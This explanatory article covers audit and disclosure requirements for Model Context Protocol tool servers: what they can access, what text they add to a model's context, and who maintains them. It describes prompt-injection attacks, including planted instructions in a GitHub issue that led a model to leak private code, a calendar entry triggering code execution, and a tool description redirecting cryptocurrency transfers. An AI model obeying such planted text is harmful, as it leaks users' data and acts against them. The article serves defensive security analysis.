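# Audit and transparency requirements for AI agent tool servers

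## How an AI assistant uses a tool server

A tool server is a program that connects an AI assistant to something outside the conversation, such as a mailbox, a folder of files or a company database. The assistant's language model only takes in and produces text and other data, so when the assistant searches a user's email, another program, often a tool server, does the searching. Audit and transparency requirements would require someone to state what a tool server can reach, what text it gives the model and who maintains it, and would enable someone else to check those statements.

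Most tool servers now communicate with assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. Before that, developers often had to write a separate connector for each combination of assistant and service. Now one mailbox server can work with any assistant that supports MCP. OpenAI and Google adopted the standard in 2025. In December of that year, Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

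According to the Model Context Protocol blog, Lead Maintainers and Core Maintainers govern the project, and changes to the standard go through written proposals. Under a rule the project announced in May 2026, a proposal cannot become final until the project's conformance suite contains a matching test. The suite checks whether software follows the protocol correctly, so a server could pass every test and still copy a user's mail to a stranger.

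In its release announcement of 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year, and reported more than 950 servers in the directory of its assistant Claude. Both sources have a stake in the protocol, and downloads measure use only loosely because automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly. The project's announcement also includes a more concrete figure from a customer, the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, where agents now make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries.

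### Host, client, model and server

The host is the assistant application, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. It runs the model or calls it over a network, assembles the context (all the text and data the model reads before its next output) and controls what the user sees. For each connected server, the host contains a separate client, a component that exchanges messages with that server only. Besides tools, a server can offer documents, which the protocol calls resources, and prompt templates.

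The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for consent and security policy. It also lists as a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history, and a server receives only what the host sends it. However, the model reads the whole context and writes the arguments of each call, so a detail from one server's results can still reach another server in an ordinary request. For this reason, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that hosts show users the inputs of a call before sending it.

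Tool servers are either local or remote. The official architecture overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026) gives an example of each. Claude Desktop launches the filesystem server locally, on the user's machine, and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. The error-monitoring company Sentry runs a remote server on its own platform, and hosts connect to it over HTTP.

An auditor can examine a local server's files on the machine where it runs, but an outsider can see only a remote server's responses, because the code stays with its publisher. A local server may still send data elsewhere. A local mailbox server, for example, has to contact the mail provider over the internet, and it may contact other addresses as well.

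### One request, step by step

A hypothetical mailbox server has three tools: `search_messages`, `read_message` and `send_message`. Its user has connected it to a mail account, so the server holds a credential for that account. The user asks the assistant to find the plumber's last message and tell him that Thursday morning works.

To learn what the server offers, the host sends it a `tools/list` request through the client. (Hosts usually do this when they connect, before the user has typed anything, and keep the answer for a while.) The server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, a description in natural language and an input schema, which is a formal list of the arguments that the tool takes. For `send_message` the definition might look like this:

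```json
{
  "name": "send_message",
  "description": "Send an email from the user's account. Use only after the user has asked for a message to go out.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string" },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  }
}
```

A definition can also carry tool annotations, optional hints such as `readOnlyHint` about how the tool behaves.

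The host combines the definitions from all connected servers into one registry and makes them available to the model. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* shows this step in sample code. A host with many servers may load definitions as it needs them instead of all at once. Either way, the definitions enter the context as text, and they are the model's only information about a tool it does not already know. The server can also provide `instructions`, free text that advises the model on how to use the server as a whole.

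Using the user's sentence and the tool definitions in its context, the model outputs a tool call with the name `search_messages` and the argument "plumber". Nothing has happened outside the host yet. An earlier edition of the Model Context Protocol overview describes how the host then intercepts the call and routes it to the right server.

Before passing the call on, the host may ask the user to approve it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends this step but does not strictly require it. Its overview page states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the same page makes "must" binding only when it is capitalized, which it is not in that sentence. The tools page uses a capitalized but weaker term, stating that there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a call. A host that runs `search_messages` immediately and asks only about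 `send_message` can therefore claim to follow the standard, and so can a host that never asks, if its vendor has a good reason.

Once the call is approved, or if it needs no approval, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The server then signs in to the mail provider with its own credential and runs the search. The protocol carries the request and the result but no record of what the server did in between. The server could read ten messages or ten thousand, keep copies or forward them to another service, and still return the same result.

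Sometimes a server needs more information to finish a call. For example, if the user has two mail accounts, the mailbox server can return an interim result with a question about which one to search. The host asks the user and repeats the original call with the answer attached. Since July 2026, a server may send such questions only while processing a client request, so every question traces back to something the user or the assistant started.

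The server returns the result, here a list of matching messages, to the host, which adds it to the context. The model then calls `read_message` for the latest one, receives the plumber's full text, and calls `send_message` with a reply it has composed. Each call goes through the same cycle. If a call fails, the specification recommends that the host give the model the error so that it can correct the arguments and try again. One sentence from the user can therefore lead to more calls than the final answer suggests. By the end, the context contains text from the user, the server's publisher and the plumber, and the model has read all of it as one sequence.

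How much of this appears on the screen depends on the host. The Model Context Protocol's official tools page recommends clearly showing which tools are available, indicating when one runs and prompting the user for confirmation, but it does not require a particular interface. The table therefore gives only a rough picture of what a user of the mailbox server could expect.

| Step | What the user normally sees | What the user normally does not see |
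|---|---|---|
| The server returns its tool list | The server's name and perhaps the names of its tools | Full descriptions, input schemas and server instructions |
| Definitions enter the context | Nothing | The exact text, and the definitions from other servers around it |
| The model selects a tool and arguments | A line or icon that names the tool | The arguments, unless the user opens the entry |
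| The host requests approval | A prompt with the tool's name, often with the arguments; nothing if the user has allowed the tool permanently | Anything that the server will do beyond the call as shown |
| The server acts | A progress indicator | Requests to the mail provider, the full reach of the credential, copies, other connections |
| The result enters the context | The assistant's own account of it | The raw result, including any text in it that addresses the model |

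### What changed in July 2026

*MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), a guide for the Agentic AI Foundation, explains that MCP began as a way for one desktop application to communicate with one local server. A lasting connection made sense in that setting. The client and server first exchanged versions and capabilities in a handshake, and over HTTP the server could issue a session ID that every later request had to include. When organisations began to run remote servers as many identical copies behind a load balancer, the session tied each client to the copy that had issued its ID.

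The revision of 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. A client can check in advance what a server supports by sending a `server/discover` request, which every server must be able to answer. To keep information between calls, such as an unfinished draft in the mailbox example, a server can return an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists these changes and the deprecation of several features, including sampling, through which a server could request output from the host's model. Jaiswal says sampling was deprecated because it complicated trust boundaries and made servers harder to reason about.

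The new rules require HTTP requests to name the method and the tool in their headers, so an organisation's network gateway can block or count calls to `send_message` without opening the body of the message. A server may no longer vary its tool list from one connection to the next, or as a side effect of earlier requests. It may still vary the list according to the caller's permissions, so an auditor who connects with a different account may receive a different list than the user's host did.

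The revision did not add any proof of identity. Servers should include a name and version in their results, but the Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns that this information is self-reported and not verified by the protocol, and that clients should not rely on it for security decisions. Anyone can write a server that reports the name of a well-known mail company. The page recommends using this information for display, logging and debugging, but displaying a false name could mislead a user.

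Servers using older versions of the protocol will remain in use for some time. The Model Context Protocol's guide for TypeScript developers, *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, describes the new version as an explicit opt-in, with existing code continuing to use the earlier protocol by default. Deprecated features normally stay in the specification for at least twelve months, according to the protocol's versioning page, although an exception allows removal after ninety days. An auditor therefore has to check which version a server uses before relying on the new rules.

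### Three questions and who could answer them

Concern about tool servers grew after security researchers showed in April 2025 that instructions hidden in a tool definition could steer a model without the user's knowledge. This attack is now called tool poisoning.

The first is access, meaning what the server can read, change or send, and with whose credentials. The mailbox server has no tool for deleting mail, but its credential may still permit deletion. The second is context, meaning all the text the server adds to what the model reads, including its definitions, instructions and results. The last is maintenance, meaning who published the mailbox server, who fixes its flaws (perhaps a different person), and who can change it after the user has approved it.

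No single party can answer every audit question about a tool server. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical deployment involves more than a user and an application, and that its authorisation relationships may cross organisational boundaries. The publisher is likely to know most about the server but also has the strongest reason to describe it favourably. A registry, which lists servers and their metadata, can check who submitted an entry but does not observe the server running. The host's vendor is much better placed to know what enters the model's context, because every tool definition and result passes through its software, but it cannot see what a remote server does with a credential.

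A deploying organisation, such as an employer that connects the mailbox server for its staff, can limit what the credential allows and monitor network traffic. Outside auditors can run tests and read code, though they need the publisher's cooperation to see a remote server's code. A regulator with the legal power could compel any of these parties to answer questions, but would still need technical help to verify the answers.

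An answer can come from disclosure, audit or enforcement, which differ in how much they prove. Disclosure is a statement, such as the publisher's declaration that the mailbox server never deletes mail. In an audit, someone checks that statement by reading the code, examining the credential's permissions or running the server against a test mailbox. Enforcement is a technical limit that holds whether or not the statement is true. For example, if the mail provider issues a credential without permission to delete, the server cannot use it to delete mail.

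Enforcement is the strongest of these where it is available, but it covers only part of the problem. The mailbox server has to read messages to do its job, and limits on its credential can't stop it from keeping copies. To know whether it keeps them, the user depends on the publisher's statement and on someone having checked it.

MCP consists mostly of rules for exchanging messages, and its specification states that the protocol cannot enforce its own principles on consent, privacy and tool safety. The specification's tools page requires servers to validate inputs, implement access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs, but the protocol has no message that lets a client confirm that a server does any of these things. A disclosure record, which is a set of statements attached to each server about its access, context, maintenance, version and testing, could at least put claims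 about these measures in a form that an auditor can test.

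## Declaring what a tool server can access

The publisher of a tool server can declare the server's access in a sentence, such as "searches, reads and sends your mail". The server's effective access, meaning everything its code could reach, depends on the account it runs under, the keys it holds and the checks its developer wrote. Effective access can exceed declared access even when the publisher is honest, because one broad permission is easier to set up than several narrow ones.

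The mailbox server's `read_message` tool only reads mail, as its description states. But the server's three tools share one token for the mail account, and `send_message` needs a token that can send, so the code behind `read_message` also runs with permission to send mail. Turning off `send_message` in the assistant keeps the model from calling that tool, but the token still permits sending, and any other code in the server can use it. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, found controls for enabling or disabling servers or tools in 77.2% of the 1,723 applications they examined.

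### The layers that decide effective access

A local server normally runs under the user's account, so the operating system lets it open any file the user can. The mailbox server could therefore read the user's tax returns and the private keys they use to log in to other computers. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *AgentBound* with a server they built. When it ran without restrictions, it read such a key and sent it over the network.

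In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a host can use a feature called roots to tell a server which folders to work in. The July 2026 revision deprecated roots, and the MCP project now suggests passing folders in tool arguments, resource addresses or the server's configuration. Naming a folder in any of these ways does not stop the server from opening files elsewhere; only the operating system or a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running a program) can do that.

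Local servers often receive their passwords and keys through environment variables, named values that a program gets when it starts. A program can read every variable it receives, so a host that passes on its whole environment also passes on keys meant for other software. Bühler and colleagues had a language model list the needs of 296 popular servers, and the lists included reading environment variables for 79.6% of them. One server's developer objected that permission to read the environment should cover only the exact variables the server uses.

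Remote servers commonly use OAuth, a standard that lets a user allow a program to act on their account with another service without giving it the password. The program receives a token with scopes, which are named permissions such as reading or sending mail. A remote mailbox server may involve two tokens. The host uses one to access the server under MCP's authorization rules, and the server uses the other to access the mail account under the mail provider's rules. An auditor who examines only the host's token learns who may call `send_message`, but not what the server may do to the mailbox.

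The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification has each server publish a metadata document that points to the service issuing the host's token and can also list scopes. According to the Model Context Protocol authorization rules, a client should request the scopes that the server names when it first refuses a request. If the server names none, the client should request every scope on the list. The list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, with further scopes requested when a task needs them, but a publisher who lists every scope will get them all at the start. Clients should also keep their existing scopes when they request more, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, so permissions can accumulate over a long task. An auditor should check the token on the first day and again after some weeks of use.

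The last layer is the server's own authorization checks. An office's mailbox server might hold one credential for every employee's mail and rely on its code to limit whose messages each caller can read. If that code has a gap, every caller has all the access the credential grants.

### Servers that don't check who is calling

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, examined a common gap they call caller identity confusion. After a user signs in once, the server stores the result and accepts calls from any program that can reach it, as though they all came from that user. In one of their examples, a server for the workplace chat service Slack signs in at startup with a powerful token. Anyone who can call the server's tools can then read and post messages without holding the token, and Slack receives only valid requests.

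To measure how common this is, Huang and colleagues wrote a program that finds where a tool call begins to run and follows the code paths from there to sensitive operations, such as opening a file or executing a command. It looks for an authorization check along each path. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the program makes trial calls to see whether they succeed. In their own validation, it identified 92.3% of the authorization logic in Python projects and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript projects.

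They rated 2,846 of 6,137 servers insecure, or 46.4%. Some of these servers had no check, some stored one successful sign-in and reused it, and others checked inconsistently while running. The paper's breakdown classes 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves about 737 without a verdict. Among servers with a verdict, about 53% were insecure. Popularity did not protect against this, since only 34.8% of the rated servers with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, the code-hosting site where users star projects they like, were secure.

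These figures do not show how many servers a stranger could attack, because the attacker must be able to send the server a call. That is easy with a remote server that accepts anyone or a local one that listens on an open network port. It is much harder with a local server that communicates only with the host that launched it, and the 46.4% figure doesn't separate these cases. Huang and colleagues also examined 87 widely used projects with over 1,000 stars each and found eight with authentication flaws that could let attackers run commands remotely. They blame the developers' implementations, not the protocol, which allows a server to reuse authorization but doesn't specify how to limit it to one caller.

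### The command that starts a local server

In 85.2% of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied, the host's instructions for launching a local server are in a configuration file. A local server's entry typically contains a command with its arguments and environment variables, and the host runs that command with the user's rights.

In April 2026 the security company OX Security and Anthropic disagreed publicly over whether this design is a flaw. OX Security argued that the official MCP libraries execute any command they receive, whether or not it starts a tool server. If an application lets an outsider influence the configuration, the outsider can run programs on the machine. OX Security wanted Anthropic to fix this in the libraries, since one change there would protect the applications built on them. Anthropic declined because it considered the behaviour expected, as this type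 of connection exists to launch local programs. It held application developers responsible for controlling what goes into the configuration.

Anthropic is right that a host has to run some command, and that a library can't easily tell a good one from a bad one. Many servers start through general-purpose launchers such as `npx`, which can download and run almost any package. But Anthropic's answer relies on every application developer to take the same precaution, and some will overlook it. Regardless of who should have fixed the problem, the start command is part of a server's access. A publisher can disclose the exact command so that a user or host can compare it with the one in the configuration file.

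### What tool annotations declare

Tool annotations, added in the March 2025 revision of MCP, are the closest thing the protocol has to a standard declaration of access. They include a display title and four yes-or-no hints. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog lists the hints' defaults. The mailbox server's publisher could truthfully fill in the hints as follows.

| Hint | What a "true" value means | Default | `read_message` | `send_message` |
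|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | true | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, and don't merely add to it | true | does not apply | false |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false | does not apply | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | true | true | true |

By default, a host should treat a tool without annotations as one that may change or destroy things, may do harm if a call is repeated, and reaches the outside world. However, many publishers leave the annotations out, and host developers vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

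The `send_message` column shows how little the vocabulary covers. "Not destructive" is correct even when the tool sends a mailbox's contents to a stranger, because sending creates a message and deletes nothing. No hint indicates whether a tool reads private data, so a tool that reads medical letters can have the same annotations as one that reads the weather forecast.

The Model Context Protocol tools page requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. *Model Context Protocol's ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for TypeScript developers, has a firmer rule that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from an untrusted server. Each host's developer decides which servers count as trusted. According to the March 2026 post, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. In those clients, the exception for trusted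 servers covers every server the user has installed.

When the maintainers first discussed annotations, they disagreed about how clients should treat the ones they couldn't trust. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title. The maintainers eventually called every annotation a hint, made annotations untrusted by default and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

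Hosmer's position is hard to fault where a hint would remove a safeguard. If a host skips its confirmation prompt for tools marked read-only, a malicious publisher has an incentive to mark a tool that deletes data as read-only. (Majeed and colleagues found a blocking approval step in only 37.2% of applications, so often there is no prompt to skip.) A hint that a tool is destructive is more credible, because a publisher gains little by falsely marking it that way. Even an untrusted hint has some value in an audit, because it is a definite claim that the auditor can test. For example, the auditor can show that a read-only hint is false if the tool deletes a message in a test mailbox.

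### Proposals for richer annotations

The March 2026 post lists five open proposals for new annotations or related features. One draft, by authors at GitHub and OpenAI who had encountered gaps while running MCP in production, would label results as well as tools. A summary in the discussion of *SEP-1862*, a related proposal, mentions labels for sensitive data, private data and malicious activity, along with rules for preserving the sensitivity labels as an agent works. If `read_message` returned a bank statement, the label would alert the host, before the model made its next call, that private data had entered the session.

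SEP-1862 deals with tools that do several things. If the mailbox server had a single `manage_messages` tool for both reading and deleting, its annotation would have to warn of deletion even for calls that only read messages. Under the proposal, the host would send the arguments to the server before making a call and get back annotations for that call. Those annotations would come from the same server, so they would deserve no more trust than the original ones.

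By April 2026, the maintainers had an interest group for these questions, led by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists four active draft proposals and limits the group to making recommendations. It leaves open whether MCP needs more static annotations and whether a few well-defined hints would work better than a large vocabulary. The July 2026 revision did not change the four existing hints.

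The March post proposes judging a new annotation by whether it would change what a client does. Few clients use the existing annotations for anything beyond confirmation prompts. As of March 2026, the post reported no known client that let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

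Publishers don't need a new standard to declare what a tool server can access. A tool definition has a `_meta` field that accepts custom entries, and an organisation that runs both the server and the client could keep a disclosure record there. Other companies' clients would ignore an entry they didn't recognise.

### Why the combination of tools matters

Even complete and honest annotations describe only one tool at a time. The March 2026 post explains this limitation with the "lethal trifecta", programmer Simon Willison's term for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions planted in a web page or an email. When an assistant has all three, an attacker who controls one piece of the untrusted content can get the model to fetch private data and send it out.

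The mailbox server has the full combination by itself, because it holds private mail, receives text from anyone who knows the address, and can send messages. If its publisher removes `send_message` to make it safer, a user who also connects a server for fetching web pages restores the ability to send data out, since the model can put private text into the address of a page it requests. Both publishers' declarations would be accurate, but neither would show the danger, because it arises only when the user connects both servers.

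Researchers have demonstrated an attack of this kind by putting instructions into the description of a Google Calendar event. The model read them through a calendar server and carried them out with a separate tool for running code on the user's machine. According to the March post, the code tool is the decisive element, because a single planted instruction can cause a leak when an assistant has unrestricted command-line access, wherever the tool came from. The post says MCP contributes by making such combinations easy to assemble.

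A single server with one broad credential can be enough to leak private data. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server. In the demonstration, the user had a public code repository and private ones, and the server's token covered them all. An attacker posted instructions for the model in an issue, a kind of public comment, on the public repository. When the user asked the assistant to review the open issues, the model read the instructions, fetched material from a private repository and published it in the public one as a proposed code change.

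The server worked as designed, and every call was within the token's permissions. An accurate declaration that the server reads and writes the user's repositories would not have warned anyone. Limiting the token to the public repository would have prevented the leak, as would Invariant Labs' proposed rule that an assistant may access only one repository per session. The model itself offered little protection, and agents also did poorly in later tests. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reported an average success rate of 84.80% for carefully crafted attacks on agents running four models, including GPT-5.

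Action tools, which change something instead of only reading or analysing it, also make up a growing share of use. Stein counted 177,436 tools and found that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage. Some of them only edit local files and couldn't send data to an outside party. But when most tools in a session can act, a host has to look harder for the ones that can send data out.

A host could track the combination while the assistant works. After the model reads a message from a stranger, for example, the host could require approval for every call that might send data out. It would need information on which tools read private data, which bring in outside text and which can send data out. For now, `openWorldHint` only roughly indicates the last two.

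### Android's permissions as a model

Phone makers faced a similar problem with apps. On Android, a developer lists the permissions an app needs in a file called the manifest, and the operating system enforces the list. An app can use the camera only if its manifest lists that permission and the user consents. Privacy labels in app stores, by contrast, depend largely on what the developer reports.

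Huang and colleagues point out that Android applies the same checks to every app at the points where apps reach protected resources, whereas each tool server's developer writes that server's authorization logic. They doubt that one permission system could govern everything tool servers do, because the resources vary so much. For the mailbox server, for example, the most important permission is the one to send mail, which is controlled by the mail provider, not the user's operating system.

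Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound, a close counterpart to Android's system, for the resources that a local computer does control. Each server has a manifest, which a sandbox called AgentBox enforces.

To draw up a vocabulary for the manifests, they collected 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers and matched each use's actions to Android permissions. After comparing these permissions with Apple's system for desktop computers, they dropped those that make sense only on phones, such as body sensors, and merged others, such as precise and approximate location. They then added environment variables, running processes and the clipboard. The resulting list has 18 capabilities in five groups: files, the underlying system, the network, devices such as cameras, and a miscellaneous group that includes location and notifications.

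A local mailbox server would declare `mcp.ac.network.client` to reach the mail provider and `mcp.ac.system.env.read` to read its key from an environment variable. These entries are generic, so the user approves the specifics when the server starts, such as the provider's exact address and the variable's name. Developers can put permissions that never change directly in the manifest. If an agent requests something the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBox aborts the execution.

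#### Generating the manifests

Few developers of existing servers will write manifests without help, so Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them. GPT-5 mini read each server's code and documentation five times and wrote five drafts, giving a reason for every capability. GPT-5 then merged the drafts into one manifest. It cost $99.25 to produce manifests for 296 popular servers, once with this vocabulary and once with Android's full list for comparison.

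The 80.9% accuracy reported in the abstract is based on a small number of replies. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% did not respond. Of the rest, 17 accepted the manifest as correct, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The 80.9% is the share of acceptances among the 21 who reached a decision. No developer reported a missing capability, but those who answered may have only looked at the list quickly, which weakens this as evidence that the list is complete.

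In a second, more thorough check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, 24 each, and compared them with the generated ones. The versions agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no entries, or about 96%, and were identical for 28 servers. However, most servers need only a few of the capabilities, so many of these agreements concern things like Bluetooth that neither version listed. Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were capabilities that the model had left out. Omissions are the worse kind of error in a disclosure because they make a server look more limited than it is. They are safer in the sandbox, where the server would fail to do something instead of doing it unannounced.

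The generated manifests also suggest that users would learn little from a plain list of capabilities, because many servers need the same few permissions. The manifests listed outgoing network access for 83.1% of the servers and file reading for 74.1%. Users would learn more from details such as which addresses a server can contact and which folders it can read.

#### What the sandbox blocks

AgentBox runs each server in a Docker container, a common type of isolated environment, without changing the server's code. The container includes only the approved folders and environment variables, and a firewall blocks every network address that the user hasn't approved. Bühler and colleagues implemented this fine-grained control for files, environment variables and the network. They describe what a full version would need for cameras, the clipboard and similar resources.

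The sandbox stopped their key-stealing server. With the network blocked, the server could read the key but not send it, and with file restrictions it couldn't read the key at all. They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. By their account of each case, AgentBox prevented eight of the attacks outright and blocked parts of one that combined several methods. In one of the eight, a maps server secretly replaced Google's address with an attacker's, and the firewall blocked the connection.

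The attacks that were not blocked either stayed within the server's permissions or manipulated only the model. In one, the description of a server for telling the time instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers. The model would make those transfers with another server's tool, so the time server itself did nothing forbidden. Another attack exploited a flaw in a database server's queries, and it was not blocked because the server needed access to the database to do its job.

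The protection slows the server only slightly. In tests, starting a server in the container took up to about 430 milliseconds longer. After that, operations such as reading a file took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux. However, the container installs the server's package before the firewall takes effect, so a malicious package could use the network during installation.

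For the mailbox server, AgentBox would protect the tax returns and the login keys but not the mail. The server has to contact the provider, and if reading and sending go through the same address, the firewall can't block one without blocking the other. The right limit there would be a token without permission to send, which only the provider can issue. A remote mailbox server wouldn't run in the user's container.

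### The access rows of a disclosure record

A disclosure record for the mailbox server therefore has to cover both its token and the access it gets from running on the user's machine. The rows below describe a local version. With a remote version, the user could still inspect the token's scopes, but not the files, stored keys or network connections.

| Entry | The mailbox server's statement | How someone could check it |
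|---|---|---|
| Start command | The exact command and its arguments | Compare it with the host's configuration file |
| Files | Its own cache folder | Run the server in a sandbox that blocks all other folders |
| Environment variables | One, containing the mail token | Start the server with that variable alone |
| Network | The mail provider's address | Block other addresses and log any attempts to reach them |
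| Token permissions | Read, send and delete; no tool needs delete | Look up the token's scopes with the mail provider |
| Permission needed by each tool | Read for `search_messages` and `read_message`; send for `send_message` | Remove one permission at a time and try each tool |
| Permitted callers | Only the host that launched the server | Attempt a call from a second program |
| Contribution to a risky combination | Reads private data, brings in text from strangers and can send data out | Compare the tools and token, then add up the entries of all connected servers |

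## Showing what a tool server adds to the model's context

A sandbox and a narrow token restrict what the mailbox server's code can reach, but a server can also influence an assistant through text alone. The model reads what the server sends and may act on it with any tool the user has connected. Context injection means that a tool server adds text to the model's context, whether the text helps or harms. Every working server does this, since a mail search that returned nothing to the model would be useless. A disclosure requirement therefore has to cover which text a server adds, how much it adds and who wrote it.

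### The routes into the context

The last column of the table gives the display rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, which are a minimum.

| Route | When the text enters | What anyone can know in advance | Display rule for hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names, descriptions and schemas | When the host loads the tools, usually before the first request | The full text, unless the server generates it at runtime | Should make clear which tools the model has; no rule on their full text |
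| Server instructions | When the host loads them, if it does | The full text | None |
| Prompt templates | When the user selects one | Titles and arguments; the full text only on request | None; typically a slash command |
| Resources | When the user, the host or the model selects one | Names and addresses of listed resources, but not their future contents | None |
| Tool results | After each call | At most their format | Should indicate that a tool ran; no rule on what it returned |
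| Error messages | After a failed call | Fixed messages, but not text quoted from other services | None |
| Requests for user input | During a call, if the host passes them on to the model | Usually nothing | Must make clear which server is asking |

An outsider can collect tool definitions by connecting to a server and requesting them. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,856 definitions this way from 100 server projects. They left out projects that generate definitions at runtime, where the text may change after it is copied.

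A server sends its instructions in its response to a `server/discover` request. According to the Model Context Protocol discovery page, this request is optional for hosts, so the same server can add different text to the model's context in different hosts.

The user decides when to use a prompt template, but the server supplies the words (Model Context Protocol, *Prompts*, 2026). Each message in a template has the role "user" or "assistant". If the mailbox server offered a template called "Summarise my week", the model could receive the publisher's sentences labelled as the user's own, when the user might have seen only the title in a menu.

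The host decides how resources enter the context, and the Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) lists automatic inclusion among the options. A server can label a resource or part of a result as intended for the user, the assistant or both. A host can use these labels to spare users raw data, but if it hid everything labelled for the assistant alone, it would hide the text an auditor most needs to see. A server's list of resources may also be incomplete, because a tool result can link to a resource that the server never listed.

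Hosts should pass a tool's error messages on to the model, and these messages are often meant to instruct it, for example to choose a date in the future. Requests for user input go to the user first. The model sees them only if the host adds the exchange to the context or a later result repeats it. The Model Context Protocol elicitation page requires the host to identify the server making the request and forbids servers to ask for passwords or keys through an ordinary form.

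A tool server can also add to the model's context through sampling. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, sampling is deprecated but will keep working until it is removed, so an audit still has to check for it.

### What the host does to the text

A server's output may change before the model reads it. Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, followed 18 fixed tool results through four agent frameworks (libraries for building assistants). Google's framework preserved everything the main tests required. The frameworks from OpenAI, LangChain and Microsoft showed changes or an execution failure, and there were 13 distinct divergences in all. Some hardly matter, since most of the OpenAI framework's failures on rich content disappear if a missing optional field is treated as equivalent to an empty one. The tests ended before the results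 reached the model, so they don't show whether any of these changes affected its behaviour.

The more serious problem for an auditor is that one result can contain the same output twice, as plain text and as structured data. The specification recommends sending both for compatibility with older clients, but the two can conflict, and Patodiya included conflicting versions as stress tests. A malicious server could put harmless data in the version that a host displays and an instruction in the version that the model reads. In its roadmap of 22 August 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project acknowledges that server developers can't know which version a client will give the model, and plans to standardise one clear contract. The maintainers closed an earlier proposal on result visibility without adopting it. Another proposal, aimed at a December 2026 revision, would replace the two versions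 with outputs negotiated for each audience.

Hosts and other software also alter definitions. If two servers both offer a tool called `search`, the specification recommends that the client add a prefix or otherwise tell them apart. The software company Atlassian publishes a program that sits between host and server and shortens tool descriptions, by 70–97% according to its *MCP Compression*. The host's vendor would therefore have to disclose the text the model reads, because a server's publisher can disclose only the text it sends.

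### Counting the mailbox server's text

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A hundred tokens are roughly 75 English words.

In Shi and colleagues' sample, a tool's description averaged 55 tokens and the text describing its parameters another 100. If the mailbox server's three tools are average, their descriptions add about 465 tokens before the user types anything. Names and schema punctuation add somewhat more.

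Suppose the search for the plumber's messages then returns 20 matches, each using 60 tokens for the sender, date, subject and opening words. That result adds 1,200 tokens, more than twice as many as all the definitions. If the host passes on both a text version and a structured version, the result adds about 2,400.

The model also rereads the whole context for each output it produces. This request takes four outputs: the calls to `search_messages`, `read_message` and `send_message`, and the final answer. The model therefore reads the definitions four times (almost 1,900 tokens) and the search result three times (3,600 tokens). Providers can store and reuse the processing of unchanged text, which reduces the expense but doesn't free space in the context.

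These amounts are minor for one small server, but a server with a hundred average tools would add about 15,500 tokens per reading. Atlassian, which is promoting its own remedy, says a single large server can use 10,000 to 17,000 tokens or more, and the estimate from the independent average falls within that range. According to the project's roadmap, the full tool list takes up context before the first question, and tool selection tends to get worse as the list grows. The maintainers are working on a way for servers to present a few tools first and reveal others as needed.

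Results can be much larger. Microsoft's *Tool-space Interference* reports tools that returned more than 128,000 tokens in one response, enough to overflow the context of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. MCP sets no limit on response length. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) notes that MCP also doesn't specify how much of a server's metadata and output the model must receive. In practice, implementations insert full schemas and outputs, which leaves less space for the user's request and the model's intermediate reasoning. If an assistant forgets the start of a long conversation, the user has no easy way to tell that a tool server filled the context.

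### Tool poisoning

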